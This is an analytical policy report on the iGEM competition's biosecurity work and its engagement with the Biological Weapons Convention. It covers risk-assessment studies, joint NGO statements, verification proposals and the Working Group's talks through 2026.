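Independent evidence is scarce. *Biosafety Considerations of Synthetic Biology in the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM)* (Guan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) examined how teams had handled new safety requirements. It found that more teams were reporting on safety and that their assessments had generally improved, though gaps remained. The study is encouraging, but it is about safety more than weapons and predates most of the present programme. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* credits iGEM with educating "thousands of young scientists" about security. That is a plausible count of the people iGEM has reached, but it is little evidence of how they behave afterwards.

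The most careful test is only partly independent, because researchers from Stanford University carried it out with the iGEM Foundation. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), 49 recent student participants and 18 experienced reviewers each judged up to four real iGEM projects. The students rated each project's risk before and after working through questions from US government guidance about possible harms and benefits. On average, their ratings did not change. One questionnaire provides only a little education, and these students may have known the questions already, but the result gives some reason to doubt that prompting young scientists to reflect will change their judgement. The students rated the projects as somewhat riskier than the reviewers did, at 2.9 against 2.3 on a five-point scale, which suggests that they were not complacent.

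The experts also disagreed with one another. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on insects would have stopped it altogether. If a quarter of all reviewers would do the same, a random panel of five would include none of them about 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵). The study probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the researchers picked borderline projects and the experts worked alone. Still, whether a doubtful project goes ahead may depend on who reviews it, and any government that copied iGEM's model would have the same problem.

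### Objections to the argument

Most of what is known about the programme comes from people who run or advise it. They chose which cases to publish, and cases that taught them something make better papers than cases that went nowhere. iGEM's best answer is that it has also published its failures, including in the Minnesota paper, which suggests that it wasn't only seeking praise.

A competition also has leverage over its members that a treaty lacks, because students fill in the forms to win medals and can only enter as part of a team. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* counts the team requirement as a limit on iGEM's reach, since participants must belong to a group at an institution. Someone planning an attack alone would have no reason to join one. Millett and colleagues accept that a competition differs greatly from a country and present iGEM as a testbed for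 rules before governments adopt them. This is a fair reply, but it only supports using iGEM to improve rules for willing scientists. Police and intelligence services would still have to deal with the unwilling ones.

Secret state programmes are a harder problem, which neither Millett's post nor the safety programme's case studies address. A government that wanted biological weapons could choose its own staff, swear them to secrecy and tell them the work was defensive. A strong norm might lead someone inside such a programme to refuse or speak out, but no study of iGEM participants could show how likely that is. Detecting secret programmes is a matter for verification, which iGEM took up as a separate project.

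The last objection is that iGEM may add to the danger by spreading skills. *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012), a case study for the International Risk Governance Council, listed the spread of bioengineering skills as a security risk, alongside the sale of synthetic DNA and the publication of sensitive research. A later review of the council's work, *The International Risk Governance Council*, mentions iGEM by name. According to the review, standard, interchangeable parts lowered the skill needed for genetic engineering, and people worried that genetic engineering would spread from universities to high schools and from company laboratories to garages. The review adds that newer techniques such as CRISPR gene editing, which don't need standard parts, then sped up the spread. The skills would probably have spread without iGEM, though more slowly at first.

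iGEM's defenders can also point out that its rules keep the most dangerous pathogens out of students' hands. The *Nonproliferation Review* article cites work by Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, who treat the idea that synthetic biology makes biological weapons easy as a set of "myths". But the programme's own experience gives some support to the worry. After Minnesota, Millett and colleagues concluded that gene drives may be within reach of small groups of non-specialists with few resources. They also advised the United States to consider whether training more gene drive experts would make risky research more likely. The same question applies to a competition that trains thousands of students a year, and nobody has measured whether the caution it teaches outweighs the skill.

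## What iGEM has said and signed on science review and compliance

The iGEM Foundation is known to have endorsed one text addressed to States Parties, a joint NGO statement from December 2017. It later published its own report on checking compliance, and two of its staff co-wrote a technical paper on the subject. Other documents are connected with iGEM more loosely, through details such as a signatory's job title, a sponsored essay prize or a post on its blog, and they don't commit the Foundation to anything. There is no known statement to States Parties in the Foundation's own name, and the Calgary students who addressed them in 2014 did so as a university team.

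### What iGEM endorsed in 2017

Evans, Ilchmann, Lentzos and colleagues (2017) wrote the *Joint NGO Statement to the Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London read it out on 5 December, the day after iGEM's lunchtime event, on behalf of 40 individuals and 19 organisations, including the iGEM Foundation. Piers Millett, whom iGEM listed that year as its Director of Safety, was one of the seven drafters, but he signed for his consultancy, Biosecure. iGEM therefore endorsed the statement but had no formal part in drafting it.

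Organisations could then speak for themselves to add detail or "express alternate views". Richard Guthrie's report on the day, BWPP's *The general debate concludes, the start of exchange of views* (2017), lists twelve that did, and iGEM is not among them. iGEM presumably accepted the joint text as it stood, but nothing shows which parts it cared about most.

The NGOs argued that biology was changing too fast for a review every five years, a point that States Parties had already accepted. The NGOs backed a proposal from Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries, for several open-ended working groups, which any State Party could join. One group, on science and technology, would regularly review broad trends, study some developments in depth, and recommend ways for States Parties to reduce the risks and make the most of the benefits.

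The NGOs also wanted a chair whom technical experts would find credible, and a scientific officer in the treaty's secretariat, the ISU, to keep the work going between meetings. They wanted the groups to draw on expertise from outside governments, which would have given an organisation like iGEM a regular way to contribute.

Their requests on compliance were much more cautious. They asked for a critical look at the yearly confidence-building reports, more use of the treaty's consultation procedure, and more voluntary schemes in which countries review one another's work. The text never mentions verification, so iGEM's signature is not evidence that the Foundation supported inspections in 2017.

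The 19 NGOs also wanted the annual meetings to be able to recommend action without waiting for the next Review Conference. Iran took the opposite position on the same day. According to Guthrie, its delegation wanted the meetings to keep their existing mandate to "discuss, and promote common understanding", and was not convinced that going further would strengthen the treaty. Under the consensus rule, Iran could block the change on its own.

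The agreement that States Parties reached later that week gave the NGOs part of what they wanted. It set up a yearly meeting on science, MX2, but only for two days. The ISU got no science officer and stayed at three staff until the 2022 Review Conference, although the NGOs had called five the proper baseline.

### The 2022 statement

It is unclear whether iGEM endorsed any of the joint statements between 2018 and 2021. NTI (2018) summarises the first, which called for more engagement with scientists and more money for the treaty, but does not list the other endorsers.

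The Foundation did not endorse the 2022 *Joint NGO Statement* to the Ninth Review Conference, so the requests in it are not the Foundation's own. Yorgo El Moubayed, from Lebanon, and José Garza-Martínez, from Mexico, signed as individuals with an iGEM affiliation; Garza-Martínez also listed a university. Sandra Matinyi, one of iGEM's ten delegates that year, signed under the name of another organisation, SynBio Africa. The Foundation may have disagreed with the text, or it may have missed the deadline.

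The two statements differ in what they asked for.

| Subject | 2017, endorsed by the iGEM Foundation | 2022, endorsed by two people with an iGEM affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing science | A working group open to all members | A process to monitor, analyse and forecast developments, in no particular form |
| Leadership and staff | A technically credible chair and a scientific officer | A science officer |
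| Results | Recommendations on risks and benefits | Reports to States Parties, and more contact between scientists and diplomats |
| Related work | Reviews by states and scientists continue alongside | Model national science policies, attention to computing, and closer work with the chemical weapons body |
| Compliance | Better yearly reports, consultation and voluntary transparency | The same, plus a study of what tools could now assess compliance |

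The biggest change in 2022 was that the signatories connected science with compliance. They wanted States Parties to consider how new technology could help monitor and investigate biological activity, and to reconsider proposals that "were once technically or politically infeasible". They still valued voluntary visits, but said these could not replace mandatory participation by every member. iGEM was working on the same question that year.

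### iGEM reopens the question of verification

In March 2022 the iGEM Foundation held a workshop at Wilton Park, a British conference centre, and developed the report *A Model Compliance Regime for the Biological Weapons Convention* from it. Boldrini, writing for iGEM's Responsibility Program, calls it "our report", so it is the closest thing to a Foundation position on compliance. However, such reports often record what a group of experts discussed, and the title alone does not commit iGEM to any particular measure.

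The Foundation also helped launch NTI's essay competition that year. According to iGEM, entrants had to explain how modern science could help create "an effective and politically acceptable verification protocol", and people from the iGEM community met twice to discuss the question. The wording implies that a protocol is worth having, which suggests that iGEM was sympathetic to the idea, though the entrants did not speak for iGEM.

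*Feasibility of On-Site Verification* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022), a related paper, makes the technical argument. It reopened a question that governments had last examined together in 1993 through VEREX, a group of government experts that the 1991 Review Conference set up to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993, according to the disarmament website The Trench. The experts assessed possible measures and how much confidence each could give that a country was complying with the treaty. Their report was encouraging enough for a Special Conference in 1994 to set up the negotiations that collapsed in 2001.

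Millett and colleagues thought the technical findings were out of date. In a passage that Boldrini quotes, they point out that in 1993 few people used computers and the internet as we know it did not exist. Making a worm produce a green fluorescent protein was a major breakthrough then, but school students can do it now. Because the tools have changed so much, the answer about verification may have changed too.

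The paper assesses today's technology against the States Parties' own criteria. This was a sensible choice because it makes the new results comparable with the old ones, and governments can't easily object to their own standards. The paper mostly considers on-site measures, which require physical access to a facility, but it also covers off-site measures, which don't. It concludes that identifying non-compliance "might be feasible" by using a variety of measures together and collecting many sources of information and signs of unusual behaviour.

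Such signs might include unusual outbreaks, odd purchases of laboratory equipment and a sudden burden on hospitals, according to *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a later brief for the International Science Council. The brief proposes comparing these signs with the yearly reports and with what countries already tell the World Health Organization. Satellite images could add information, and inspectors with portable DNA sequencers could test samples on the spot.

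A combination of measures could work better than any single one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that one of 1,000 facilities is making weapons, and that a warning sign appears at 90 per cent of guilty facilities and 10 per cent of innocent ones. An inspector who relied on that sign alone would suspect about 100 innocent facilities, and the chance that any one suspect was guilty would be under 1 per cent. If the inspector required three such signs, about one innocent facility would remain under suspicion, and the chance of guilt would rise to about 42 per cent.

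However, the inspector would now miss a guilty facility about 27 per cent of the time. The calculation also depends on the signs being independent, but a government with a good cover story, such as a new vaccine plant, could explain several of them at once.

The paper gives the views of its six authors, of whom only Millett and Tessa Alexanian listed the iGEM Foundation as their affiliation. The others came from Harvard, Oxford and two companies, including Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. Millett and Alexanian have since moved to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, where they wrote about the treaty again in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026). iGEM may therefore have lost much of its expertise on this subject.

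### The case against verification

The basic objection to verification is that the ban in Article I depends on purpose, so an inspector who finds a dangerous microbe still has to work out what it is for. *Creating a Verification Protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention*, which NTI (2022) published from the essay competition, divides verification into gathering information, analysing it and judging whether a country has complied. New technology helps most with the first two, while the third still requires a judgement about intent.

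Zakaria and Naik, who favour verification, accept that nobody could check all biological research. They write that inspecting only the highest-security laboratories would not be enough, because weapons could also come from a network of small laboratories with benchtop DNA synthesis machines. They also think watchlists of known pathogens can create a false sense of security, much as iGEM found when its own screening missed a gene drive.

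They propose grading countries on a scale instead of passing or failing them, so that a country without the money to comply fully would get help. This is fair to poorer countries, but it only partly addresses compliance, because a country could have excellent laboratory laws and still run a secret weapons programme.

Governments have also worried that inspections could harm their companies. *Leveraging Advances in Biotechnology*, a paper from NTI (2022), attributes the American withdrawal in 2001 to concerns about intellectual property as well as doubts that verification would work. A company might reasonably fear that foreign inspectors would learn its trade secrets.

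Some of the nostalgia for the failed protocol may also be misplaced. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) is a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, by a former New Zealand diplomat who was serving during the talks. According to UNIDIR's summary, the protocol has become "almost an article of faith" for some countries, but in 2001 the negotiators were still far from agreeing on a regime that could give real confidence.

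Millett and colleagues answer the technical objection by claiming only that several kinds of evidence together might expose a country violating the convention, not that any single inspection could prove a country's compliance. They also accept that advances in biology create challenges for verification as well as opportunities. This is a good case for a new technical study, but a weaker one for expecting a treaty to catch a determined government, which would know what the inspectors were looking for.

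It also does little to answer the political objection, since the paper examines whether verification is scientifically and technically feasible. James Revill, who helped draft the NGO statement of 2017, describes the same problem from inside the UN. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, welcomes methods that negotiators lacked in the 1990s, such as microbial forensics and open-source research. But he still sees a gap between what is technically possible and what member states will accept.

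iGEM's blog has published a more enthusiastic view. Suresh, in *Navigating the Path to Biosecurity*, calls verification mechanisms "indispensable" and suggests starting with audits, warning signs and rapid investigations. Neha Suresh had a role in the iGEM community but attended the December 2023 session with NTI's youth delegation. The post reports personal impressions of the meeting, and the Foundation did not present it as policy.

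### Designing a scientific body

Governments have found science review easier to discuss than verification, but they have disagreed about who should do it. At the 2022 Review Conference, Russia promoted a scientific advisory committee. In 2017, the NGOs had preferred a group open to every member. A small committee can study a subject closely and write a coherent report, but countries without a seat may not trust it. An open group avoids that problem, but its discussions can easily turn into another diplomatic negotiation.

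While the Working Group was considering how to design the science mechanism, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies that had also endorsed the 2017 statement, tested a hybrid model. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), the organisers wanted to learn how such a body would choose topics and experts, set an agenda and agree on a report. They had planned a single meeting but decided that they needed two parts to test the model properly. The first, held online on 14 November 2023, simulated the open-ended body.

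The chair of the BWC Working Group also chose a hybrid. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, proposes a review group that would be open to all States Parties and meet four days a year. A reporting committee of up to 25 people, nominated by States Parties and drawn from the larger group, would meet six days a year. Temporary groups could address narrow technical questions. The mechanism would have only an advisory role, and its mandate would need renewal at the next Review Conference.

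This would give the NGOs most of what they requested in 2017: yearly review, an open group, recommendations to States Parties and dedicated staff. The number of staff is uncertain because one part of the draft creates three new ISU posts to cover science, cooperation and other tasks, while another assigns three posts to science alone. Governments would nominate the committee's members, so an outside group such as iGEM would have no guaranteed seat.

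Another proposal in the draft, closer to iGEM's everyday work, would set up an international network for biological security education, with free teaching materials and exchanges for students and teachers.

On verification, the draft only proposes further talks. A new open-ended group would consider on-site and off-site approaches, mandatory declarations and ways to investigate suspected violations. The chair provisionally gave it 20 days a year. The draft notes that combinations of measures could provide more credible evidence, as Millett and colleagues similarly concluded. The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, which would be in about 2032 on the usual five-year cycle.

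### The talks in late 2026

States Parties had hoped to finish the Working Group's report by the end of 2025. Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) noted that the August session had made progress on the draft, and that President Trump had told the UN a month later that the United States would lead on enforcing the treaty. But the group did not settle the text at its December session, and negotiations continued into 2026.

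The ninth session took place from 17 to 21 August 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026). NTI reports that delegates made progress on how often the science mechanism would report and how it would compile its findings for Review Conferences. In the session's last two days, UNIDIR (2026) and the ISU held side discussions on designing a lasting advisory body. In the dispute over technology transfers, some countries wanted easier access to materials and expertise, while others insisted on their right to refuse transfers that might help someone make weapons.

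Guterres addressed the group on 7 December 2026, during its last planned session. If the group agrees on a report, the 2027 Review Conference will still have to decide what to do with it. States Parties could also call a Special Conference sooner.

Guterres warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, The Brussels Times reported. Zakaria and Naik write that AI could help someone design a more harmful virus but could also help inspectors interpret satellite images. iGEM has made no known statement on AI at the BWC. The 2017 text it endorsed does not mention AI. Suresh suggests using AI for monitoring in a post, but not on the Foundation's behalf.
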